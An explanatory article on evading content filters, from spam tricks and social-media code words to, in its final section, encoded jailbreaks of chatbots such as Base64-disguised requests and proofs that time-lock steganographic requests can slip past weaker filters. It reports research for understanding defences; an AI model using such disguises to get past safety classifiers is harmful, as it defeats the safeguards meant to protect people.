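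Bursztein and colleagues compared vectorizers on news articles, product and business reviews, and short requests sorted by purpose, but not on email. RETVec averaged 88.0% accuracy, against 87.1% for the next best. Its advantage grew to as much as 15% when a fifth of the words contained typos. On the two English-only collections, an older method called fastText did slightly better on clean text.

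The only figures for email come from Google itself. Google (2023) reported that replacing the old vectorizer in Gmail's spam classifier improved spam detection by 38% and cut the false positive rate by 19.4%. The classifier also needed 83% less time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Google did not give the detection or false positive rates before or after the change. If the 38% is a relative increase, the old classifier caught at most about 72% of the spam in the comparison, since a 38% increase on anything higher would exceed 100%. That would be very poor for Gmail as a whole, so the comparison probably covered only the text classifier, perhaps on mail that had already passed other checks.

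Character tricks still had some use before then. Thirteen years after Liu and Stamm's tool, Sokolov, Olufowobi and Herndon considered look-alike characters a remaining weakness in spam filters in *Visual Spoofing in content based spam detection* (2020).

### Text that the recipient never sees

Spammers can also write some text for the filter and other text for the reader. Most email programs display HTML and CSS, the languages that set the layout and style of web pages, so a sender can add white words on a white background. This makes padding much more attractive, because customers could see the random words in early spam, while hidden words leave the sales pitch intact.

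Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, looked for hidden text in an archive of more than eight million spam emails received between 2003 and 2018. They made two lists of words for each email they could use. One came from the email's source with the formatting removed, which is roughly what a simple filter reads. The other came from running character-recognition software on a screenshot of the displayed email. Words that appeared only in the first list might be hidden from the reader.

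They then examined 984 emails by hand and found hidden content in 370. This does not mean that 38% of spam hides text, because they chose the sample to cover different years, lengths and degrees of mismatch. Some emails used more than one method:

| What the sender hid | Emails | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passages, such as text from books or web pages | 214 | To add innocent words |
| Characters inside a suspicious word | 186 | To break up the word for the filter only |
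| Extra words inside a sentence | 23 | To break up a suspicious phrase |

The third method does not appear in the sample after 2011. Betts and colleagues suggest that it worked less well, or that it required too much knowledge of how a particular filter processed sentences. Senders most often hid text by changing its colour (264 emails), followed by shrinking it (218), often to 3 pixels or less.

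A filter can check for tiny text fairly easily, because legitimate senders have little reason to use it. Text hidden by its colour is harder to detect, because its visibility also depends on the background colour, and both colours may be set elsewhere in the email. A filter can avoid this problem by displaying the message and reading the result, as the study did, but that takes far more computing than reading the source. The study shows what spammers tried but not how often it worked, because Betts and colleagues did not run the emails through any filter.

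### Which tricks died out and which persisted

If filters drive spammers to change their methods, a trick should become less common once filters detect it. In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb tested this by running one version of SpamAssassin on several years of archived spam and counting how often each trick appeared. Some tricks nearly disappeared, which they called extinction, and others stayed in use even though the filter could detect them, which they called co-existence. They also had a category for "complex" trends. Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* later repeated the study on 169,274 emails from five years and formally defined Pu and Webb's categories.

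In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases, dated 2002 to 2009, on the same 2,223,353 spam emails, because a single version cannot show when each trick became detectable. Spam traps, addresses set up only to attract spam, had collected the emails between 1998 and 2010. The researchers used only rules that examined the message itself and switched off those that consulted outside lists, because old copies of the lists were not always available.

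New rules worked best on spam from around the time of their release and then matched less and less. The 2007 release, for example, was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. This fits a pattern in which developers write rules for the spam they have just seen and spammers respond by changing it. For individual tricks, the results differed widely:

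| Sign that a rule looked for | Share of spam before the rule | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Sender's address ending in numbers | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer with a name typical of a home connection | 1% | 7% |

The signs that nearly vanished are mostly easy to remove, such as an incorrect date or the use of capitals. Of the ten persistent signs that Guerra and colleagues list, five concern how the sending computer identified itself. Spammers were increasingly sending through botnets, networks of other people's computers that they had taken over, and they could not easily make these computers look like proper mail servers. A sign can therefore persist because it is difficult to change, even if it helps identify the message as spam.

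Timing alone does not prove that a filter caused a trick to disappear. Spammers' use of HTML to break up words peaked in 2003 and then fell slowly, and Pu and Webb attribute the decline to better detection. But SpamAssassin's rules for the trick arrived only in 2004, after the decline had begun, so other filters or something else may have started it. "Extinction" may also mean only that the versions of a trick that a rule recognises have disappeared. Betts and colleagues still found hidden characters inside words in much later spam.

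Old methods also survived because spammers did not all adapt at the same pace. In 2010, about 60% of spam was easiest to detect with the newest rules, but an older release detected the rest better. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders used outdated software or did not know that their tricks had stopped working. About 11% of the collection largely escaped all six releases. Most of it dated from before 2002, and the researchers think that earlier filters had caught it but developers dropped those rules when it became rare. They recommend combining old and new filters, since removing old rules gives old tricks a chance to return. Virus Bulletin's *Left-to-right override makes a return in spam* (2014) describes one such return, a phishing email that used invisible characters to reverse the display direction of parts of the text.

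### Senders, links and banks

A spammer can reword a message for almost nothing, but still needs a computer to send it, somewhere to send customers and a way to be paid. Defences that target these needs do not depend on the message's wording.

The oldest of these methods is sender reputation. According to Sørensen and Larsen, Paul Vixie introduced the first widely shared blacklist in 1997. A receiving mail server looks up the sending server's address on the list and, if it has a history of spam, can refuse the message before any filter reads the text. Spammers reacted by sending through badly secured servers and later through botnets, whose many addresses had no bad history yet. Blacklists made sending spam more complicated but didn't stop it, and they can also block innocent people who share a server with a spammer.

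Authentication deals with a different weakness, namely that email was designed to let anyone write any address in the "From" line. Three standards now work together to check it:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain (such as example.com) publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a digital signature, which shows that the domain approved the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
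- **DMARC** checks that one of these results matches the domain in the "From" line, and lets the owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

A message that passes authentication may still be spam, because a spammer can register a domain and authenticate it correctly. Authentication makes impersonation harder and sender reputation more reliable, since the receiver knows which domain to credit or blame.

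Most spam has to lead the reader to a website, so filters can use shared lists of the links that spam advertises. The same shop's address may appear in millions of messages, however often the wording changes. SpamAssassin checks a message's links against these lists and adds many points to its spam score for a match. Spammers can register new domains faster than the lists add them, and *The game goes on*, a talk at the 2006 Virus Bulletin conference, mentions their search for loopholes in domain registration. Spammers can also disguise the link itself. Symantec reported a low but steady number of spam messages with look-alike characters in their web addresses, which the reader's software converted back into working links. Filters therefore need to normalise links too before checking them against the lists.

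In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues studied the whole business behind spam to find which part would be hardest to replace. They collected three months of spam from 2010, followed the links, and grouped the websites by the sales organisation behind them. They concentrated on medicines, copies of luxury goods, and software. Then they placed more than 100 orders, using payment cards whose issuer could tell them which bank had accepted the money for the seller.

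The websites used many domains and hosting companies, but three banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A seller can replace a blocked domain within minutes for a few dollars. Arranging a new bank account that accepts card payments takes much longer, and few banks would provide one for this trade. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that card companies and banks refusing these payments could do more damage to the trade than closing websites one at a time.

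The study identified a weak point but did not test what would happen if banks acted on it. It also covered only spam that sells goods by card. Blocking these sellers' accounts would not stop phishing emails that steal passwords or fraudsters' requests for bank transfers, because neither involves a purchase.

### How large providers filter in 2025–2026

Large providers now require bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail users to use all three standards, make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing mail and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed in May 2025 for its consumer email services. In November 2025, Google began to enforce its rules more strictly, including by rejecting mail that broke them.

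Google says that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion messages, in 2024. The drop shows that senders complied, but not how much spam disappeared, because many of those messages may have been legitimate mail from badly configured servers.

Google also says that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. At exactly 99.9%, about 15 million a day would still arrive. The percentage depends on how Google counts the spam it missed, and Google has not published enough detail for outsiders to check it. The percentage also covers the whole system, not just the text classifier. If Gmail refuses a message because of the sender's reputation, nobody learns whether the classifier would have caught it.

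That overlap makes it difficult to say how much each defence contributes. Guerra and colleagues and Sørensen and Larsen all switched off the outside lists, so their results describe text rules alone. Google's RETVec figures describe a change to one component and don't show how many more spam emails the rest of Gmail would have let through without it. Proofpoint's test comes closest to measuring what one defence adds, but it covers one signal in one company's filter in 2006. Virus Bulletin noted in 2014 that filters had become good at their job and looked at far more than content, but that they still examined content and spammers still disguised it.

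## Code words on social platforms, from banned hashtags to extremist slang

Email providers improved their filters by checking things that spammers find hard to change, such as the sending computer and the advertised website. Those checks help less on a social platform, where most writers use ordinary accounts and sell nothing. Filters there depend more on the wording of a post, and people who expect a platform to delete or hide a post often use code words. Many code words are ordinary words spelled normally, so normalisation has nothing to correct, and a filter that learns from examples will see many harmless uses of them.

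### How "harmony" became "river crab"

In 2004 the Chinese Communist Party announced the goal of a "harmonious society", which the government later cited as a reason for internet censorship. According to WordDisk's *River crab (Internet slang)*, censors blocked the word for censorship, so users began to say "harmonised" for "censored". When censors blocked "harmonious" too, users replaced it with "river crab" (héxiè), which differs from "harmony" (héxié) only in the tone of the second syllable. Some people now write "aquatic product" instead. China Digital Times' *River crab* adds that "crab" was already slang for a bully, and that users say a deleted post has been "river-crabbed".

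Code words often emerge when a filter blocks a term, or people expect it to, and someone coins a substitute. Readers work out its meaning from the sound and the rest of the sentence, then start using it themselves. Eventually the word may become so widely known that the censors know it too, and users need another. The change from "river crab" to "aquatic product" may be an exception, since WordDisk mentions no ban on "river crab" before "aquatic product" appeared. People also vary their code words for fun, and a word can stay in use as a joke or a protest long after it has stopped being secret. WYSU's *Don't get 'river-crabbed!'* (2024) describes "river-crabbed" as current slang.

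A group that wants to grow, or just wants strangers to understand its posts, must choose code words that newcomers can work out or look up, and moderators can do the same. Two friends could agree on a word that nobody else would guess, but it would be useless for reaching the public. The group's advantage over moderators is mostly time, because it can use a new word until enough outsiders notice.

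New words are easy to coin in Chinese, where 80% of single-syllable sounds have more than one meaning, according to Internet Monitor's *The Chinese Language as a Weapon*. Writers can also split a character into its parts. In an example from The World of Chinese's *Getting Mouthy* (2022), 枪 (gun) becomes 木仓, the characters for "wood" and "warehouse". A program could undo this obfuscation by rejoining the parts. Sound-alikes are harder to filter, because a filter that converted every word to its pronunciation would also catch people writing about actual crabs. The microblogging platform Weibo nevertheless announced a crackdown in July 2022 on "inappropriate content" posted with homophones or emojis.

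People sometimes adopt code words before a term is banned. Amnesty International's *Pho noodles and pandas* (2020) reports that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, people in China who questioned whether the national Red Cross could distribute supplies expected censors to block its name. They wrote "red ten" instead, because the character for ten (十) looks like a cross. A code word therefore shows what its users think is forbidden, which may not match what the platform blocks.

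### Instagram's banned hashtags

Around April 2012, Instagram stopped returning search results for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and added warnings to others. Hashtags are labels that users search to find posts on a topic, so a disguised one is useful only if others search for the same disguise. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) used about 2.5 million public posts from 2011 to 2014 to study what happened next.

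The researchers could not search for the banned tags, so they started from nine related tags that still worked. They found the popular tags that appeared alongside these and removed any that were ambiguous or about recovery. This gave them 6.5 million posts. Instagram had restricted 17 of the 200 most common tags. The researchers used search patterns to collect strings similar to those 17, then checked by hand which were variants. They found 672 altered spellings, or about 40 for each restricted tag.

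The variants became more elaborate over time. Communities that used them showed 15 to 30% more participation and support for eating disorders, and their posts mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide more often. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) concluded that the bans made the problem worse.

Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, measured spelling changes more exactly using edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one word into another. The second tag in their title is one edit from the first (an "a" replaces the "o"), and the third is two edits away because it also adds a "y".

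| Edits from the restricted tag | Different variants | Share of posts with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.07% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.60% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

The figures for one edit probably overstate how much disguise there was. Two of the three most common variants with one edit are "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", which people would use even without a ban. The more heavily edited variants grew fastest, but the most common ones with three or four edits came from users adding "123" to a single tag, which is more like starting a new tag than gradually distorting a word.

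A comparison with Twitter, which had not restricted these tags, gives better evidence that the ban had an effect. On Instagram, the share of posts with a variant rose by 13.1 percentage points after April 2012. A sample of 4,043 tweets showed no significant change, and only 23 tweets had a variant more than one edit from the original. The Twitter sample begins in January 2012, though, so it covers only about three months before the ban. The two platforms also had somewhat different users.

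New members used the most altered spellings and tended to return to standard ones over time. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have been proving they belonged. They also note that some "newcomers" may have been old members who returned with spellings that seemed safer after Instagram closed their accounts. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations because Instagram did not reveal when each person had joined. In either case, many people learned the variants within weeks of their first post on the topic, so the variants cannot have been very secret.

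The 15 to 30% figure overstates the link between disguise and popularity. When Stewart and colleagues compared posts by the same member, those with a variant did not differ significantly in likes or comments from those without. Posts with more heavily altered tags got slightly more likes but no more comments. Much of the higher engagement may therefore be due to more committed members using variants more.

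Neither study could count the people who never found the community because the obvious tag no longer worked, so the evidence does not establish that "it makes it worse". *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared eating disorder discussions on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok, and found that weaker moderation on Twitter/X allowed echo chambers that amplified pro-anorexia content. That comparison does not isolate the effect of blocking hashtags, but it suggests that doing nothing is a poor alternative.

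Stevie Chancellor proposed leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations when someone selected one, or suggesting recovery-related terms in the search box. Users would then have less reason to invent a new tag, because the old one would still work. TikTok later both blocked searches for one common tag and sent users to mental health resources, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024). The paper also lists tags that people used to get around moderation there. The most frequent, a misspelling of a recovery tag, appeared 138 times, and 69 of those posts also carried the tag "recovery". Blocking the misspelling could therefore have hidden posts by people who were trying to get better.

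Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users who avoided hashtags and other textual clues, so that only the images and the connections between accounts showed what a post was about. No list of variants can catch a label that users leave out. Leaving it out also makes the posts harder for strangers to find, so the community loses newcomers.

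### Algospeak on TikTok

Algospeak is wording people change because they think an algorithm will otherwise remove or hide their posts. Well-known examples are "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex". In June and July 2022, three researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators, mostly Americans, who used algospeak in videos about subjects such as sex education, race, LGBTQ+ life and books.

Nine of the 19 creators described learning by trial and error. If TikTok removed a video or showed it to hardly anyone, the creator changed a word and tried again. Some copied the wording of people whose videos had stayed up. Most of the 19 concluded that TikTok searched captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords. Several also suspected that it checked the audio, so they whispered words or replaced them with gestures.

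Creators thought that new words worked better than altered spellings. One said that TikTok could recognize "s3x", so people had moved to "seggs". Another had found "unalive" more reliable than the original word with punctuation inside it. They also noticed that popular substitutes stopped working. One creator's impression was that algospeak worked about 90% of the time. The researchers had recruited people because they used algospeak, and nobody outside TikTok could check whether a particular video had done badly because the platform had suppressed it or because few people liked it.

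Creators also complained that moderation ignored context. One who taught people about sexual assault had a video removed after writing the word "harassment", apparently because TikTok classified the video as harassment. Another, who talked about racism, had problems even when mentioning the colour white. He said that videos containing racist abuse usually stayed up while videos criticising it came down. A word filter can easily produce this result, because people who condemn abuse often have to name it, while abusers can use code words.

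### What Chinese creators thought they had to hide

Interviews cannot show how common algospeak is, because the interviewer picks people who use it. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) measured it in 200,913 Chinese film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which were also on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The videos suited the study because narrators usually say the original word aloud and change only the caption.

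Zhao extracted the captions with software that reads text in images, then used a version of GPT-4o to look for words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters for no linguistic reason, such as 麻y for 麻药 (anaesthetic). Zhao checked every proposed pair by hand and kept 2,067 altered terms for the dictionary. It leaves out emojis, invented euphemisms and skipped words, so the results are minimum estimates.

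About 80% of the channels altered words at least once, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. The rates by topic were also low:

| Topic | Altered uses | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.51% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.25% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.47% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.23% |
| "Most", "first" and similar claims | 10,082 | 1.79% |

Across all 15 topics, creators altered these terms about 2.7% of the time. They left even words for killing unaltered about 94% of the time. The practice was widespread but inconsistent, and a minority of channels did most of it.

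To find out what creators feared, Zhao used two commercial programs, Cizhua and Check51, which advise creators on words that might get them into trouble. He restored the original words in a random 5% of the captions, then ran the programs on them. Of the 171 terms that creators had altered, 61 (35.7%) triggered a warning from at least one program. Neither program flagged the plain form of the other 110. Because Zhao didn't run the programs on the disguised forms, these figures don't measure whether the programs can detect disguises.

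The programs also produced 947 and 3,116 warnings, most of them about words that creators had left unchanged. Zhao notes that the programs' makers have a reason to exaggerate, since a tool that warns too often looks useful. Neither program is Douyin's own filter, so the comparison shows that creators and the programs disagree about which words are risky, but it doesn't show who is right.

Douyin says that many of the restrictions creators try to avoid do not exist. One of its vice presidents said that creators write 米 (rice) for "money" because of rumours, and that the rules they had in mind applied only to people selling goods. Chinese advertising law forbids claims such as "the best" or "the first", and platforms enforce it against merchants, but creators were applying the same caution to film plots. Zhao attributes this to a lack of trust, since people who cannot see how moderation works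 have little reason to believe a platform's denials.

Videos with a built-in advertisement had an alteration rate 1.26 percentage points lower, other things being equal, although Zhao had expected creators with sponsors to be more careful. Those creators do seem to have altered more of the absolute claims that advertising law restricts. Only 498 videos had a built-in advertisement, and Zhao's tables give conflicting rates for some topics, so the pattern by topic is uncertain.

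Politically sensitive terms hardly appear in the dictionary. Zhao suspects that creators avoid those subjects completely because the penalty would be too severe. If so, counting altered words misses the strongest form of self-censorship, and a platform with very little algospeak could have either lenient rules or penalties that scare creators away from sensitive subjects. Creators who post the same captioned video on every platform also tend to write the captions for the strictest one, so YouTube viewers read words altered for Douyin rules that do not apply there.

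### Extremists and borrowed words

The people described so far mostly wanted to talk about a subject without losing their audience. Extremist groups use the same methods to spread hatred or to organise, and they often want outsiders to misunderstand them.

In September 2016, Google's sister company Jigsaw described software that would detect abusive comments. Users of the message board 4chan responded with a campaign called Operation Google, in which they replaced slurs with the names of technology companies and products. "Google", for example, stood for Black people. The aim was to force Google to either let the abuse through or filter its own name. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) collected tweets written in this code for *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*.

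The campaign also shows how hard it is to launch a code in public. Its organisers had to publish the list so that others could join in, and journalists soon printed it. The words also looked odd in use, because people rarely write about "Googles" in the plural or accuse them of crimes. A person who had never seen the list could tell that something was wrong, but a filter that scored each word separately would miss it, because the only words to score were a harmless company name and perhaps some angry language.

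"Boogaloo" began as a joke based on the title of a 1984 film sequel. By 2019 parts of the American far right and the anti-government gun movement were using it to mean a second civil war. After platforms began to act against the term in 2020, supporters wrote "big igloo" or "big luau", and some wore Hawaiian shirts to demonstrations to refer to the luau. The new names sound enough like the original for a newcomer to make the connection, much as "river crab" does. They also gave supporters images to use, which a text filter would not detect.

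A dog whistle is a coded expression with one meaning for the general public and another, often hateful, for an in-group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which can mean "worldly" to most readers and "Jewish" to some. Politicians used such expressions long before there were filters to evade. Their main advantage is that a speaker can insist on the ordinary meaning if someone objects. A moderator who removes a post for using one may also be punishing someone who did intend the ordinary meaning.

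### Toxicity scorers and altered spelling

The software that Jigsaw announced became Perspective, which it opened to other developers in 2017. Perspective scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic, and website owners have used it to sort comments or warn the writer. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) soon showed that small changes defeated it. The score of one comment that called people stupid fell from 86% to 2% when the researchers put a full stop inside the insult. Perspective also gave high scores to harmless sentences that denied an insult, as in "not an idiot", because it gave too much weight to the insulting word.

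*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Tran and colleagues, 2022) describes Jigsaw's later model, which handles several languages at once. Like the email component RETVec, it reads text character by character to cope with misspellings. This approach cannot connect "cosmopolitan" with its hidden meaning, because the word is spelled correctly.

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested this weakness by taking hateful sentences from an existing test set and changing only the name of the group under attack, using an ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective gave the dog-whistle versions lower toxicity scores. Part of the drop may be reasonable, since many readers would not recognise the target and would find the sentence less offensive. But the intended readers would understand it, and a platform that relied on the score would let the sentence through.

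Making a scorer stricter would also hurt the people its mistakes already harm. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label African Americans' tweets offensive as other people's. Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, found that Perspective rated many well-known drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often use words among friends that would be insults from a stranger, while a practised extremist can write politely. In both studies, the scores reflected a group's style of writing rather than the purpose of what its members wrote.

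Jigsaw has announced that it will close Perspective at the end of 2026. Websites that depend on it will have to use another scorer or a general language model to judge comments.

### Finding code words from their context

A code word keeps its usual spelling but appears among different words. Programs can use this difference by giving each word an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the words that tend to appear around it. Words used in similar ways get similar lists. In ordinary posts, the list for "Skype" is close to those for words such as "Zoom" and "call", while in posts written in the 2016 code it is close to the lists one would expect for the name of an ethnic group.

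In *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks*, Magu and Luo (2018) started with hateful tweets that contained one known code word, linked words with similar embeddings into a network, and looked for other words in similar positions. An analyst who knows one code word can use this method to find others, but only with a collection of posts in which people use the code often. If a word appears in its secret sense once in a thousand uses, a single embedding for the word will mostly reflect the other 999.

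*Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu et al., 2021) looks for code words in individual sentences instead of averaging over all of a word's uses. The program takes real sentences that contain known terms for, say, drugs, and hides those terms. A language model then predicts what might fill each gap. After "he sold me an ounce of", it will suggest drugs, and if it has learned from a forum where people say "pot", it will suggest that too. Words that fit many such gaps are candidate code words. A second step estimates what each candidate means, which helps moderators who notice an odd word but don't know whether it breaks a rule.

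Zhu and colleagues report detection accuracy 30 to 400% higher than earlier methods. The gain is relative to methods that often did badly, so a person still needs to check the program's list. Finding a code word also doesn't show which posts use it in its coded sense. If people seldom use it that way, even an accurate classifier may flag mostly innocent posts, just as a monitor looking for rare misconduct raises mostly false alarms.

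Large language models can help detect code words because their training data includes many explanations of slang and dog whistles. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of more than 300 dog whistles and asked GPT-3 to identify them and explain their meanings. Its performance varied widely with the type of dog whistle and the group it targeted. Models probably do best on terms that journalists and scholars have discussed at length, which moderators can already look up.

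An easier task is to give a model a known dog whistle and ask whether a particular sentence uses the coded meaning. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) did this in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* with text from Reddit and the US Congress, producing a collection of 16,550 examples they considered reliable. They kept only cases the models were confident about, which makes the collection cleaner but less useful for studying the ambiguous posts that a moderator would most want help with.

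Discovering new terms is much harder. In *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024), Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues tested whether programs could find unknown dog whistles in very large collections of posts. The best existing systems failed to produce meaningful results on three social media datasets. The researchers' own system did better by first searching for posts that resembled known examples and then asking a language model to examine them.

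In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) examined 13,780 heavily coded posts from 721,236 Reddit discussions of climate change. A language model's ratings of harm agreed fairly well with the expert consensus, with a kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Ordinary readers could recognise euphemistic labels, but only people with expert knowledge could recognise misused scientific jargon. Agarwal and Falade therefore recommend teaching users about the labels and sending posts that misuse jargon to specialists. The posts had already scored high on a measure of evasion, so the result doesn't show how well a model would pick them out of everyday conversation.

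### Human analysts and networks

In 2016, journalists at the news site Mic explained that antisemitic users were putting three pairs of brackets around certain names to mark people as Jewish and direct abuse at them. Search engines ignored punctuation, so nobody could look the mark up, and a filter that normalised text by stripping punctuation would have deleted the only evidence. The journalists learned the meaning from people who used the mark and from people targeted with it. They also reported on a browser extension that added the brackets automatically, which Google then removed from its store.

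After the brackets drew publicity, many Jewish users and their supporters put them around their own names in defiance. Within days, a rule that treated every use as hateful would have flagged the victims, so moderators had to consider who was writing and about whom.

Facebook faced a similar difficulty with "boogaloo", because people also used the word for a dance, a film or a joke. In May 2020 it banned the term and its variants only when they accompanied images or statements about armed violence. On 30 June it removed a network of 220 Facebook accounts, 95 Instagram accounts, 28 pages and 106 groups that it linked to violence, along with more than 400 other groups that hosted similar material. Facebook identified the core of the network by how its members were connected and what they had done, so they could not have avoided removal by writing "big igloo" instead of "boogaloo".

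Connections are harder to change than words, for much the same reason that spammers found it hard to replace a bank. A banned member can invent a new term in seconds, but the term is useless until they find their old contacts again, and those contacts may lead investigators to the new account. Evidence from connections also produces false positives, because researchers, journalists and curious people join the same groups. Facebook said at the time that it expected members to try to return with new terminology.

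## Disguised requests to chatbots and the classifiers that screen them, 2023 to today

Spammers and extremists have to disguise words in ways that people can still read. A disguised request to a chatbot only has to be readable by the chatbot, and large language models can read many kinds of text that most people cannot. A jailbreak is a request that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks rely on role play or persuasion, but those that rely on disguised text are the most similar to older filter evasion. Developers have responded with filters that screen both users' requests and the model's answers.

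### Why early chatbots answered requests they refused in plain words

A chatbot first learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection, which is called pretraining, and later learns to refuse harmful requests from a much smaller set of examples. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argued that disguised requests worked because pretraining covered kinds of text that the refusal training did not. In pretraining, a model picks up encodings and other unusual ways of writing, and becomes able to follow instructions in them. The refusal examples probably contained little such text, so the model had never learned to refuse requests written that way. The paper called this "mismatched generalization". It also described a second weakness, "competing objectives", in which the wording of a request makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training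 to refuse.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) tested a range of attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. When the requests were written plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude answered none. When they were encoded in Base64, a common text encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%. The best combinations of tricks reached 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. For every request, at least one of the attacks worked on each model.

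GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it could not understand them. A more capable model therefore had a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked. The evidence is limited because Wei and colleagues counted any answer on the forbidden topic as a success without checking its accuracy. They could also test their explanation only indirectly, since the companies did not publish their training data.

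Training against one kind of attack did not stop the others. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request framed as role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but it still answered encoded ones. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare this to an arms race in computer security, which defenders lose as long as a new attack takes far less effort than a new defence. They mention a short phrase that overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses the explanation from 2023, applying it to attacks that a model resists one at a time but may not resist in combination.

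A separate filter can catch harmful requests that the model's own training misses, but it cannot recognise one written in an encoding it cannot decode. Wei and colleagues therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### The argument that a weaker filter must miss something

Two later papers support this idea with proofs. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that reads only the model's answer and judges it by its meaning. The paper assumes the model can apply any reversible rule the user gives it, the filter has no access to that rule, and a disguised answer is as harmful as the original if the user can reverse the disguise.

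Suppose the filter forbids an answer F and allows an answer A. A model can follow a reversible rule that swaps the two, writing A in place of F. The user can reverse the swap and recover F, so by the third assumption the filter should have blocked A as well. The same reasoning applies to every other allowed answer, so the filter must block everything or allow everything.

An attacker would have difficulty finding a suitable rule. Someone who can write a rule that swaps A and F already knows F and does not need to ask for it. A real attacker needs a general rule that works on text they have not seen, and the model has to apply it without errors. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes, although a model that can run code could apply a rule exactly. General rules also tend to produce strange-looking text, which a filter could block without decoding.

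Even if a filter allowed only two answers, a user could in principle let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and ask for the forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions, which a provider could easily notice. A more practical attack is to ask for harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards, but the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit.

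Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, deal with filters that read the user's request. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing time to solve. It has four steps:

1. Take a program that writes innocent requests and chooses at random among many possible wordings.
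2. The attacker replaces the random choices with ones that spell out a time-lock puzzle, whose solution is a harmful request. The text still reads like an innocent request.
3. The model recovers the choices, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.
4. A filter that runs much faster than the model has no time to solve the puzzle, and until it does, the puzzle looks just like ordinary random choices.

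This is steganography, so the filter would have to block innocent requests to block the harmful ones. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that it cannot examine the model's internals.

Ball and colleagues prove only that some model with this weakness can exist. They accept that the model they construct may be contrived, but warn that flaws which once looked artificial have led to real attacks, including the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A normal chatbot would need to be told to look for a puzzle, and a filter could notice that instruction.

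### What the proofs leave open

The main result of Ball and colleagues does not cover a filter as capable as the model. They object that a developer would have to make sure that such a filter was safe, and might as well use it in place of the model. This is a reason to doubt that such a filter is worth building, but does not show that it would fail. They also prove, under further assumptions, that some stronger filters can fail. In one case, the model shares a secret key with the attacker. In another, the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise, which is less of a problem for step-by-step weapons instructions than for, say, a business plan with a subtly discriminatory effect.

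Glukhov and colleagues note that their strict result does not apply to a filter that reads the request and the answer together. The user normally has to explain the rule in the request, so such a filter has the information it needs to reverse the disguise.

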